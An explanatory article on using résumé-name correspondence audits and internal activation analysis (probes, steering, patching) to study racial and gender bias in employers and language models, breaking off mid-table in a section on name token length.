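# Using internal representations of names to audit demographic bias in language models

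## What is a name audit, and what can be read inside a language model?

A name audit is a test for discrimination. A researcher prepares applications that are alike except for the applicant's name, chooses names that people associate with different races or sexes, and compares the resulting decisions. Social scientists have long used this method to test employers. They also call it a correspondence audit, because the applicant and employer communicate only in writing. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which may come to screen job applicants or assess loans.

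An audit of an employer can usually observe only its decisions. Anyone with a copy of a language model can also record the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, or change those numbers and see how the answer is affected. A behavioural audit compares only the answers, while an internal audit reads or alters the numbers in between. Internal audits need an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published, and so far they have mostly dealt with US names, Black and White applicants, and men and women. Their added value depends on what a name audit establishes, which is clearest in the field experiments on employers.

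### Names on résumés

A survey might show that Black workers earn less than White workers with the same schooling and experience. But employers know things about workers that the survey leaves out, so the gap might come from race or from one of those other things. To address this problem, some researchers sent matched pairs of trained actors to job interviews. But two actors never match completely, they know what the study is for, and they are expensive. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) used fictitious résumés instead of actors.

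Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four fictitious résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. To choose the first names, they used Massachusetts birth certificates from the late 1970s to find those with the most lopsided ratios of Black to White babies, then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but not to many of the people they asked.

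Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for résumés with Black-sounding names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. That is 50% more callbacks, about the increase that eight extra years of work experience would have brought. Most employers called nobody, and the two groups fared equally for 88% of the advertisements. Employers favoured the White-sounding names for 8.4% of advertisements and the Black-sounding names for 3.5%, so the whole gap comes from about one advertisement in eight.

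Random assignment turns this gap into a causal finding. Write $Y_i(W)$ for the outcome that résumé $i$ would get under a White-sounding name (1 for a callback, 0 for none) and $Y_i(B)$ for its outcome under a Black-sounding one. The effect of the name on that résumé is $Y_i(W) - Y_i(B)$. Nobody can observe it, because the employer sees the résumé under one name only. But chance alone decided which name, so the two groups of résumés should be alike on average in everything else, including whatever the researchers forgot to measure. The difference between the two callback rates then estimates the average effect over all $n$ résumés:

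$$\bar{Y}_W - \bar{Y}_B \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\,Y_i(W) - Y_i(B)\,\bigr]$$

Bertrand and Mullainathan could check that randomly assigning names to the résumés had produced similar groups. In each group, 72% of the résumés listed a college degree, and average experience was 7.86 years in one and 7.83 in the other. An employer who ignored names would have called the two groups equally often, regardless of how strong the competing applicants were.

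This experiment, though, measures the effect of a name rather than of race itself. Bertrand and Mullainathan concede in a footnote that, strictly, their effects concern "the racial soundingness of names". Some employers may not have inferred race from the names. Many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names, so the gap does not measure what the average Black applicant faces. Race itself cannot be randomised, even in principle, because an experimenter cannot change a person's race and leave everything else the same. An applicant who had always been a member of another race would have a different history, and very likely a different résumé.

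Several proposals try to say what such experiments do vary. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study the effect of the applicant's race as the decision-maker perceives it, rather than her actual race. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into components, some of which an experimenter can vary. The philosopher Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that both make a simple experiment harder to understand than it is. For example, perception cannot stand in for race everywhere, because this employer's perception of an applicant has nothing to do with how she got her qualifications. According to Weinberger, the experimenter manipulates a signal, and the name matters only because employers treat it as a reliable sign of race. They keep doing so because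 they do not know that the name was assigned at random and is therefore not linked to any real person.

Weinberger's description helps to show where the inference is weak. Moving from "the name made a difference" to "race made a difference" requires a separate argument that the two names differ in what they convey about race and not in something else, such as social class. Neither randomising the names nor using a larger sample provides that argument.

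A larger sample does help researchers find out which companies discriminate, because they need many replies from each one. To do this, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. They aimed for 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and eight applications per job. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. Adjusted for the other traits on the applications, region and timing, the gap is 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate.

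That is far below the 50% of 2004, partly because these employers contacted many more applicants overall, which makes the same gap in points a smaller proportion. Very large employers may also be less biased than the rest. Kline and colleagues estimate that the racial gap varies across companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. They identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black names, limiting the expected share of false accusations to 5%. Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the gap between the sexes varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. An auditor who looked only at the average would have reported that sex made no difference.

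### The same application, twice

Both experiments had to compare different résumés, because no employer would fail to notice the same one arriving under two names. A language model removes this obstacle. A researcher can submit an application under one name and then the identical application under another, each in a fresh session, so that nothing from the first run carries over into the second. $Y_i(W)$ and $Y_i(B)$ are then both on record, and the effect of the name on a single application becomes something to measure, where the field experimenters had to infer an average. Repetition costs little. Among the earlier audits that *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews, one of hiring and salary advice ran to over 750,000 prompts, and a comparison of different cues for the same group to 14.8 million. (A prompt is the text that a user or researcher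 submits; a cue is anything in it that suggests a person's group.)

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) applied the design to mortgages. Their prompt tells the model to act as an expert mortgage underwriter, lists the applicant's name, credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and asks for a single letter, A to approve or B to deny. For example, the same application, with an income of $85,000 and a requested loan of $300,000, could be submitted once for Emily Walsh and once for Lakisha Washington. Chatbots normally pick their words partly at random, which would make the comparison less precise. Tripathy and Buckmann avoid this by blocking every reply except the two letters and comparing the scores the model assigns to them. The letter with the higher score is the decision. The margin is the score for A minus the score for B, and it shows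 shifts too small to change the decision.

If the letters differ between Emily and Lakisha, the two runs form a discordant pair. Suppose that out of $N$ pairs the model approves $b$ under the White name only and $c$ under the Black name only. All other pairs cancel, so the gap in approval rates is

$$\frac{b-c}{N}.$$

If $b = c = 50$ in a thousand pairs, the gap is zero even though the name decided the outcome in a hundred pairs. The cancellation that Kline and colleagues found for sex across employers can thus also occur within a single decision-maker, which is a reason to count discordant pairs as well as compare rates.

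The other advantage of the model is that investigators can inspect its internal computation. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2019) argued that, under suitable rules, algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove than it is with people, because investigators could "examine and interrogate the entire decision process". A language model's decision process is a very large number of multiplications and additions, so examining it requires some vocabulary.

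### From tokens to directions

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they split words. One model from Meta needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens*, a teaching tool (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). A model might keep "Emily" whole but split "Lakisha" into two or three tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer reads the lists, computes something from them and adds its result back in. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and the running total that the layers read from and add to is called the residual stream. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has 24 layers and 2,880 numbers in each activation, according to *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models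 from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). That makes about 69,000 numbers for every token in the application.

In these models, the computation at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. In the mortgage example, everything before the applicant's name therefore yields the same activations in both runs. The activations first differ at the name, and the difference can spread through the income, the loan and the other details to the last token, where the model produces its A or B. Tripathy and Buckmann compare the two runs at the last token because by then the model could have combined any information it took from the name with the applicant's finances.

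An activation of 2,880 numbers is a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Much of the research rests on the hypothesis that models encode concepts as directions, so that moving a point along the right arrow makes it, say, more "female" and leaves other matters roughly as they were. The simplest way to look for a demographic direction is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. For paired applications, with $h^{l}_{i,B}$ as the activation at layer $l$ for application $i$ under the Black name and $h^{l}_{i,W}$ under the White name, the difference of means is

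$$\mu^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{l}_{i,B} - h^{l}_{i,W}\right).$$

The same recipe can be applied to concepts other than race. Marks and Tegmark (2024) used it on true and false statements and found that adding or subtracting the difference between the two averages changes how strongly the model favours TRUE over FALSE. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, reproduces this result.

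Invented numbers make the formula concrete. Let an activation have two numbers instead of 2,880, and let there be three applications.

| Application | Under the White name | Under the Black name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (6, 2) | (8, 5) | (2, 3) |
| Average | (4, 1) | (5, 4) | (1, 3) |

The demographic direction is $\mu = (1, 3)$, and its length, $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$, measures how far apart the groups lie on average. The first number varies mostly with the application and the second mostly with the name. Because each difference is between two versions of the same application, the finances cancel in $\mu$, as they do when decisions are compared.

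### Reading and intervening

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict an attribute from activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. With the weights 0 and 1 and the constant −2.5, the sum is positive for every Black name in the table and negative for every White one, so one could fairly say that this toy model represents the applicant's group.

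A model may represent information without using it. Suppose that the later layers use only the first number, a sort of risk score, and approve an application whenever it is below 4.5. Applications 1 and 2 then succeed under both names and application 3 fails under both, so there is no discordant pair. The number that the probe relies on doesn't affect any decision. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), a study of probes for continuous quantities, calls a direction "dead weight" for a probe if the probe puts much weight on it but changing it does almost nothing to the model's output.

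To find out what a model uses, a researcher has to intervene, which means changing an activation in the middle of a run and letting the remaining layers finish. Lincroft and colleagues draw the line in the same place: reading an activation shows what the model represents, and altering it shows what the model uses. Two interventions recur in this field. Steering adds a multiple of a direction,

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\mu,$$

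where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. An interchange intervention, or patching, replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt about the city of the Colosseum, which the model completes with "Rome". After they paste in an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris".

Steering and patching can disagree, as application 2 shows. Under the White name its activation is (4, 0), which means approval. Steering with strength 1 gives (4, 0) + (1, 3) = (5, 3), and the decision flips to denial. Patching in the activation that the same application has under the Black name gives (4, 4), and the approval stands. Steering applies the average effect of the name, but here the actual effect on the first number was zero, so the flip does not mean that this applicant would have lost the mortgage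 by having another name. It does show that the average difference between the groups has a part that pushes towards denial. A careful behavioural audit would also have found this, since the margin (here 4.5 minus the first number) is on average one point lower under the Black names.

The steering strength matters for the same reason. At strength 1, steering adds the average difference between the groups. Tripathy and Buckmann used strengths up to 40, which in the toy example would add (40, 120) to activations whose largest entry is 8. A model's response to a change that large is evidence of what adding the direction can do, but much weaker evidence of what a name does in ordinary use.

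So a study that opens the model may be answering any of three questions, and the literature does not always keep them apart:

1. Does the answer change when the name changes?
2. Does the model represent the applicant's group?
3. Does that representation affect the answer?

Comparing the model's answers across names is enough to show whether the name affects them. If it does, some difference in the activations must have carried the effect, because the name has no other route to the answer. That difference could represent race or sex, but it could also reflect how rare the name is or how many tokens it takes up. If the answer stays the same, the model may not represent the group at all, may represent it without using it, or may use it in ways that cancel out or are too weak to change the decision. A probe can help rule out the first possibility, but distinguishing the others requires an intervention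 whose strength and comparison match the claim being tested.

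## How well does a name signal race or gender?

A name audit works only if the person reading the application associates the name with the race or gender the researcher intended. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) counted 89 correspondence audits since 1970 that used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five had tested beforehand how people perceived the names, and more than a third had taken them from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from one other well-known list. Language models add uncertainty, because a name that most Americans read as Black may have little effect on what a model infers.

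### How people read names

Gaddis recruited 7,881 people in the US through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed each of them 20 first names. He chose 200 names from New York State birth records for 1994 to 2012: 80 that he classed as Black, 80 as White and 40 as Hispanic. Respondents typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each name, or "none". Some saw only first names, while others saw them with a surname. The share of answers that matched the intended race depended heavily on the surname:

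| | First name only | With a Black surname | With a White surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black first names | 75.0% | 82.5% | 66.5% |
| White first names | 87.3% | 67.9% | 92.4% |

Few US surnames strongly signal that someone is Black. Only nine of the thousand most common have a Black majority, and even among people named Jackson, just 53% are Black. Washington is an exception at 90%, so the name Lakisha Washington in the mortgage example signals race about as strongly as a US name can. Gaddis mentions three audits of job applicants that ran at about the same time, in many of the same cities, but reached quite different findings on race. One of them, which paired generic or White first names with Black surnames, found no discrimination.

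First names also vary a great deal in how clearly they signal race. When the surname was Black, more than 95% of respondents read DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black, but fewer than 65% did so for Bria, Sade and Jasmine. Much of this variation follows the social class of the people who use the name. For Black names given by the least educated mothers, 91.8% of answers matched the intended race, compared with 59.5% for those given by the most educated mothers. The difference remained when Gaddis controlled for the share of mothers using each name who were Black. White names showed a weaker pattern in the opposite direction, with matches rising from 64.0% for the least educated mothers to 75.7% for the most educated.

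A little algebra shows what misreading does to an audit. Suppose that employers respond only to the race they perceive, and that perceiving an applicant as Black lowers the callback rate by $\delta$. If a share $p$ of employers read the Black name as Black, and a share $q$ mistakenly read the White name as Black, the audit will find a gap of

$$(p - q)\,\delta.$$

If $\delta$ is 4 percentage points and $q$ is zero, the gap is 3.7 points for names that 91.8% of employers read correctly and 2.4 points for names that 59.5% read correctly, even though the employers are equally prejudiced in both cases. Misreading shrinks the gap but cannot reverse it as long as $p$ exceeds $q$. The true $p$ may well be lower than in surveys, because a survey question about race makes people think about race, while a manager skimming résumés may not be thinking about it.

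Researchers now have much better data for choosing names. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. Three other surveys, in 2021, collected more than 44,000 ratings of 600 full names. Even the most recognisable Black name among the 600, Lakisha Jackson, was identified as Black in only 89% of its ratings, and the most recognisable White name, Thomas Wagner, was identified as White in 93%. Respondents also assumed that people with the Black names had less education and lower incomes, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of race.

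Names also suggest age. Johfre (2020) tested 228 American names and found that most strongly signal age, and that people are much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as White than as Black. But the age people associate with a name is a poor guide to when people with that name were born.

Sex is usually easier to signal than race, since most common first names in the US leave little doubt about it. Some names are ambiguous, and *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jean, a woman's name in English and a man's in French. No first name reliably identifies a non-binary person. The racial signal can also vary with gender. Gaddis's respondents recognised 77.3% of Black men's names as Black but only 71.9% of Black women's, so an audit that compares racial gaps between men and women has a slightly weaker racial signal for the women.

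### Where name lists come from

Most audits start from records that show what share of a name's bearers belong to each group, rather than from how people perceive the name. The choice of records matters more than one might expect.

Birth records, which Gaddis used, cover nearly everyone born in a state but omit people born abroad. Voter files cover adult citizens who have registered. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) uses voter files from six Southern states where more than 90% of voters report their own race, and covers 136,000 first names. Mortgage applications cover people who try to buy or refinance a home. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) lists 4,250 first names drawn from 2.7 million entries in these applications.

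These populations differ in their racial make-up, and the difference feeds directly into the figures for each name. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{Black}\mid\text{name})}{P(\text{White}\mid\text{name})} = \frac{P(\text{name}\mid\text{Black})}{P(\text{name}\mid\text{White})}\times\frac{P(\text{Black})}{P(\text{White})}.$$

Suppose a name is ten times as common among Black people as among White people. The voter files are 21.8% Black and 62.8% White, so the odds that someone with the name is Black rather than White are 10 × 21.8/62.8, or about 3.5 to 1. Counting only Black and White bearers, 78% are Black. The mortgage data are 4.2% Black and 82.3% White, so the odds are about 0.5 to 1 and the share is 34%. A researcher who accepts only names with a Black majority would therefore keep this name when using the voter files and drop it when using the mortgage data. Rosenman and colleagues suspect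 that their own voter-file list slightly overstates how often first names belong to Black people and that Tzioumis's mortgage list understates it. One remedy, used in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, is to rescale each group's counts in the mortgage data to match its numbers in the census.

An audit depends on the share of readers who call a name Black, which even a perfect list of its bearers' race would not predict. A respondent who has to give one answer will sensibly give the most likely one. In the New York records, 80% of children called Jamal had Black mothers. If everybody knew that figure, everybody would answer "Black", and the recognition rate would be 100%. By the same logic, a name with a 40% Black share and a 60% White share would score zero. Gaddis suggests that if perceptions followed the records exactly, people would take Jamal for something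 other than Black 20% of the time, but that would require some respondents to choose a less likely answer.

Only a small share of Black people have a distinctively Black first name. Of the Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012, only 18.9% received a name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did. Tzioumis likewise found that first names identify Black mortgage applicants poorly, because most of those applicants had a first name for which less than 20% of bearers were Black.

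### Names compared with other cues

*Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model responds to a name as it responds to other signs of race. This is the comparison with 14.8 million prompts mentioned earlier. In the title, "demographic probing" means giving a model prompts that contain demographic cues and comparing its answers, not probing its activations. The study is a purely behavioural audit.

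The prompts are requests for advice from a user. Some describe a symptom and ask whether to see a doctor, some describe a job offer and ask what salary to request, and some describe a situation and ask whether it is illegal. The models had to reply with yes, no or a number. Tonneau and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and one proprietary model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They signalled race in four ways:

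- Names: a line before the request gives the user's first name, as if the chatbot had remembered it. The names come from the lists of Elder and Hayes, Rosenman and colleagues, and Tzioumis, with the 50 most distinctive names from each list for each combination of race and sex.
- Explicit labels: a similar line states that the user is, for example, a Black male.
- Dialogue history: the request follows an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person of known race and sex.
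- Dialect: GPT-5 nano rewrote the request in African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked every piece of the translation.

If the four cues measure the same thing, they should change the answers in similar ways. For each request, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with one, then correlated these shifts across requests. Within the same racial group, the shifts from the three name lists had a correlation of about 0.99, although the lists have few names in common. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit labels, about 0.7 between dialogue histories and the other cues, and only 0.49 between dialect and the rest.

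The 0.99 is less reassuring than it looks, because the shifts for Black names and for White names also correlate at about 0.99. The shift from a Black name can be written as $f + r_B$ and the shift from a White name as $f + r_W$, where $f$ is the effect of adding any name at all. If $f$ is much larger than $r_B$ and $r_W$, every list of names will correlate with every other, whatever race the names suggest. Part of the 0.84 has the same explanation, since explicit labels appear in the same kind of remembered line. A name audit compares the two names with each other, so $f$ cancels, leaving $r_B - r_W$. These correlations show that how a prompt signals identity affects the answers more than which group it signals, but not whether different cues reveal the same racial gap.

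Tonneau and colleagues calculated the ratio of outcomes for Black and White users separately for each cue, across three tasks and three models. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least one pair of cues pointed in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for instance, the Black-to-White ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.02 depending on the cue. They also found reversals for gender in eight of the nine combinations. The gaps are mostly small, and names and dialogue histories tended to show almost none, but an auditor who chose a different cue could have reported a bias in the other direction.

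Tonneau and colleagues compared each cue's result with the majority result in the same cell and found that they differed 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Some of these disagreements were between a gap and no gap, which is milder than a reversal. Names rarely differed from the majority, and never did for gender, while dialect differed from it in six of nine cells. This is weaker support for names than it seems, because each name list counts as a separate cue. Names therefore made up as many as three of the seven or eight race cues in a cell and helped determine the majority.

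Dialect has another disadvantage. Its White comparison is the original request in standard English, because a matching White dialect would also signal region or class. Only the dialect version is reworded, so the effect of rewording, which is the dialect's equivalent of $f$, does not cancel.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, using seven models and over 10 million responses. They compared names, explicit statements and conversation histories as signs of a user's gender, race or age, on tasks that ranged from medical questions to judging who was at fault in a quarrel. Overall, the answers under different cues correlated at between 0.91 and 0.96, but the conclusions about bias depended on the cue. When the name was in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation),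 groups differed significantly in 1 of 24 combinations of task and attribute. They differed in 20 when users stated their group in their own message, and in 9 when the cue was a conversation written by real people.

Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement of a demographic attribute as a request to take it into account. That is plausible, since people seldom mention their race before asking a medical question unless they think it is relevant. If so, an audit that uses explicit labels may measure how a model responds to such a request, and overstate how differently it treats people who don't state the attribute.

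### Does the model infer race from the name?

The name effects may be small because the models do not detect the racial signal. Tonneau and colleagues tested this by giving the models the same prompts and asking them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue indicated a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
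|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Names from voter files | 11.2% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Names from mortgage data | 4.7% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Names from perception ratings | 4.7% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Dialogue histories (two datasets) | 0.1% and 1.7% | 0.2% and 0.2% | 0% and 0% |

People in Gaddis's survey recognised 75% of Black first names without a surname, so the models look far worse at the same task. Part of the difference comes from the choice of names. The voter-file list contains names such as Jamarcus and Shaquana, while the Black names drawn from the perception ratings include Jackson, Natasha and Wanda, which many Americans would not read as Black either. Another part comes from requiring a single answer. A model that treats Natasha as somewhat more likely to be Black than Emily, but still more likely to be White than Black, will answer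 "White" for both. The models may therefore encode racial information about the names despite the low rates, and probes could test whether their activations contain this finer signal.

Still, if these answers reflect what a model infers when it gives advice, a name audit could miss a large difference in how the model treats Black and White users. Among users with names from the perception ratings, Llama identified about 5% of those with Black names as Black, and at most 2% of those with White names. This makes $p - q$ in the earlier formula about 0.03. If a model gave Black users worse advice by 10 percentage points, a name audit would show a gap of only 0.3 points, which few audits could detect.

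The race a model inferred also predicted its advice better than the race the cue was supposed to signal. Tonneau and colleagues ran regressions that included both, along with the reading difficulty of the text, and compared only versions of the same request. Inferred race had a significant effect in seven of the nine cells, all except GPT-5.2's medical and legal advice, and in those seven its effect was larger than that of the intended race. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, for example, the recommendation was $1,239 higher when the model inferred that the user was Black rather than White. The intended race accounted for a difference of only $238.

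The regressions cannot establish that the model first infers a race and then acts on it. The model made its inference in a separate run, in response to a direct question, and Tonneau and colleagues caution that such answers are not direct evidence of internal representations. The regressions also did not control for the type of cue. Explicit labels almost always led the model to answer "Black", while names seldom did, so inferred race may partly reflect how directly the prompt mentioned race. In Llama's legal advice, the effect of inferred race fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.4 once Tonneau and colleagues controlled for further features of the text, such as its length and politeness, but the effect remained in most other cells.

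The wording of a request can change a model's advice even when the model does not infer the user's race from it. OLMo never classified a user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet its answers to requests in dialect differed more from its answers in standard English than any other model's did, with Black-to-White ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 in the three tasks.

### A race effect or a name effect?

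Tonneau and colleagues conclude that prompting with cues "lacks construct validity", a term from psychology for a test that does not measure the trait it is supposed to measure. For name audits, the force of this verdict depends on what they are supposed to measure. The earlier formula, extended to allow for side effects, helps to separate the possibilities. For a cue $c$, let the measured gap be

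$$G_c = (p_c - q_c)\,\delta + s_c,$$

where $\delta$ is now the effect of inferring that the person is Black, and $s_c$ is the effect of everything else that differs between the two versions of the text.

Suppose an auditor wants to measure $\delta$, a general effect of race that is the same whether a name, a dialect or a label reveals it. If the cues differed only in how strongly they signal race, the gaps would differ in size but not in direction. The direction changed in eight of nine cells, so either the side effects outweigh $\delta$, or there is no single $\delta$ because the model responds to race differently depending on how the text reveals it. In both cases, a name or any other single cue is a poor measure of a general race effect.

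An auditor may instead want to know $G_c$ for names. This avoids much of the difficulty, because any reliable difference between the paired answers is an effect of the name, whatever the model infers from it. It is also often the practical question, since a mortgage file contains a name but seldom a dialect or a statement of race. If a bank's model approves Emily Walsh and denies Lakisha Washington on identical finances, the bank cannot excuse the difference by showing that some other cue has the opposite effect. Tonneau and colleagues come close to this view when they propose treating apparent race effects as responses to specific signals.

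The narrower reading is better supported, but it limits what a name audit can show. Treating a gap between names as a gap between races requires further evidence about $s_c$. And a model that passes the audit may still treat Black applicants differently when a cover letter or a long conversation offers other clues to their race, which is especially important because most Black applicants do not have a distinctively Black name.

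Names have no obvious replacement as a cue for race. Vedula and colleagues object that names signal some attributes unreliably, mix several attributes together and cannot signal others, such as social class. They instead use descriptions of behaviour or appearance, such as praying five times a day for a Muslim. But when they asked annotators what each description suggested, none of the cues for race produced enough agreement, and they had to drop race from the test.

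Both groups that compared cues recommend using several instead of one. Tonneau and colleagues add that auditors should choose cues that people actually produce, and report the result for each cue along with the range, because opposite effects can cancel in a pooled average. They also recommend first checking how strongly each cue leads the model to infer the group, how it changes the language of the prompt, and what other social attributes it suggests. For a name audit, this would mean testing the names on the model as well as on people. To decide which cues matter most, an auditor also has to know what real applicants' documents contain. The auditor can give names the most weight for a lender that sees only forms, but should give the other cues at least as much weight for a chatbot that reads whole conversations.

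## What else changes when the name changes?

Replacing Emily Walsh with Lakisha Washington changes the race that most Americans would infer. It also replaces a common first name with a rare one and may add tokens to the prompt. The new name can suggest a different social class or age, or bring different famous people to mind. Most of these differences vary with race or gender, so they don't average out over a long list of names as unrelated differences would. That makes them confounds, because each could produce a gap by itself.

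### Frequency in the training text

Some names appear far more often than others in the text that language models learn from. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often 3,757 US first names appear in reconstructions of the training text of four early models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. In Wikipedia, the median White man's name appeared 28,455 times and the median Black man's name 21,857 times. The median White woman's name appeared 5,968 times and the median Black woman's name 1,566 times. Frequency differs more between the sexes than between the races, and the racial difference is proportionally much larger among women.

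Distinctively Black names are also rare in the population. In *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, Fryer and Levitt (2003) examined California birth certificates from 1961 to 2000. The median Black child shared a first name with 23 other children born in the state that year, and the median White child with 351. Nearly 30% of Black girls had a name given to no other child born that year, compared with 5% of White children. An auditor who picks the most distinctively Black names will therefore tend to pick rare ones.

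Activations also differ between rare and common names. Wolfe and Caliskan put every name into the same 1,000 sentences and measured how much its activations varied from one sentence to the next. The activations of rare names varied less. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its activations across sentences ranged from −0.52 to −0.76, depending on the model and layer. Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that rare names appear in only a few contexts in training, so the model adjusts their representations less to new contexts. Whatever the cause, a probe could use this difference to separate many Black women's names from White men's names without any information about race.

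The evidence that models associate rare names with unpleasant words is weaker. In BERT, Wolfe and Caliskan found a rank correlation of 0.49 between how often a non-White name appears and how closely the model associates it with pleasant rather than unpleasant words. But the correlation was near zero in GPT-2 and T5 and slightly negative in XLNet. With a shorter list of words, it disappeared in BERT too. Rare names are also not always at a disadvantage, since BERT associated common women's names with family over career more strongly than it did rare ones.

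### Token length

Tokenizers tend to give common strings their own token, so the number of tokens in a name depends heavily on the name's frequency. Token count might still have an effect separate from frequency, because a model has to assemble a split name from pieces that also occur in other words.

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the effect of token length from the effects of race and gender. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, written so that the right answer should not depend on the person's name. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a particular word. When the person was called Nichelle, for example, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" in 183 of 5,457 cases. They did this for 736 words, which gave each name a profile of 736 error rates.

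Their 686 names included up to 30 for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups, two genders and a length of one, two or three tokens. They then compared these sets two at a time, trying to predict from a name's profile which set it came from. Guessing would be right half the time. For BERT, the accuracy was close to 100% for almost every pair of sets, including sets that differed only in race and sets that differed only in token length. One exception was the pair of one-token Asian men's and women's names, which the model did not treat differently. The results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, were similar but weaker.

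So race and token length each mattered when the other was held fixed. But An and Rudinger did not hold frequency fixed, and one-token names are much more frequent on average, so some of the length effect may be a frequency effect. High accuracy also shows only that the profiles differ consistently, not how large the differences are or which group they harm.

Tokenizers still split names unequally. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked 12 tokenizers, including those of GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. For 7,469 fairly common names with a clear racial and gender association, they calculated the share that at least one tokenizer keeps whole:

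| | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 64.8% | 35.1% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 57.3% | 35.6% |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| Black | 25.2% | 12.1% |

After adjusting for frequency and number of letters, Nayeem and Rafiei found that the odds of a name being a single token were 0.42 times as high for Black names as for White ones, and 3.4 times as high for men's names as for women's. But they measured frequency by the number of Florida voters with the name, so the remaining differences could partly reflect how often people with these names appear in text.

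Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the number of tokens in a name makes a difference inside a model. They paired 200 single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching each pair on race, gender, frequency and number of letters. They gave three open-weight models a short dossier about a fellowship applicant, a job applicant, a patient or a borrower, and asked for one adjective to describe the person. They then converted the activations at a middle layer into word probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point, and weighted the adjectives on a scale from −5 to 5. Positive weights went to favourable adjectives, except for patients, where they went to adjectives expressing concern.

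On average, single-token names scored higher on all four tasks, by 0.05 to 0.13. Nearly all of this came from one model, Qwen3-4B. Its gap for the fellowship was 0.37, compared with 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.001 in Ministral 3B. By the final layer the pattern had changed:

| | Middle layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Clinical concern | 0.059 | −0.213 |
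| Lending | 0.051 | 0.081 |

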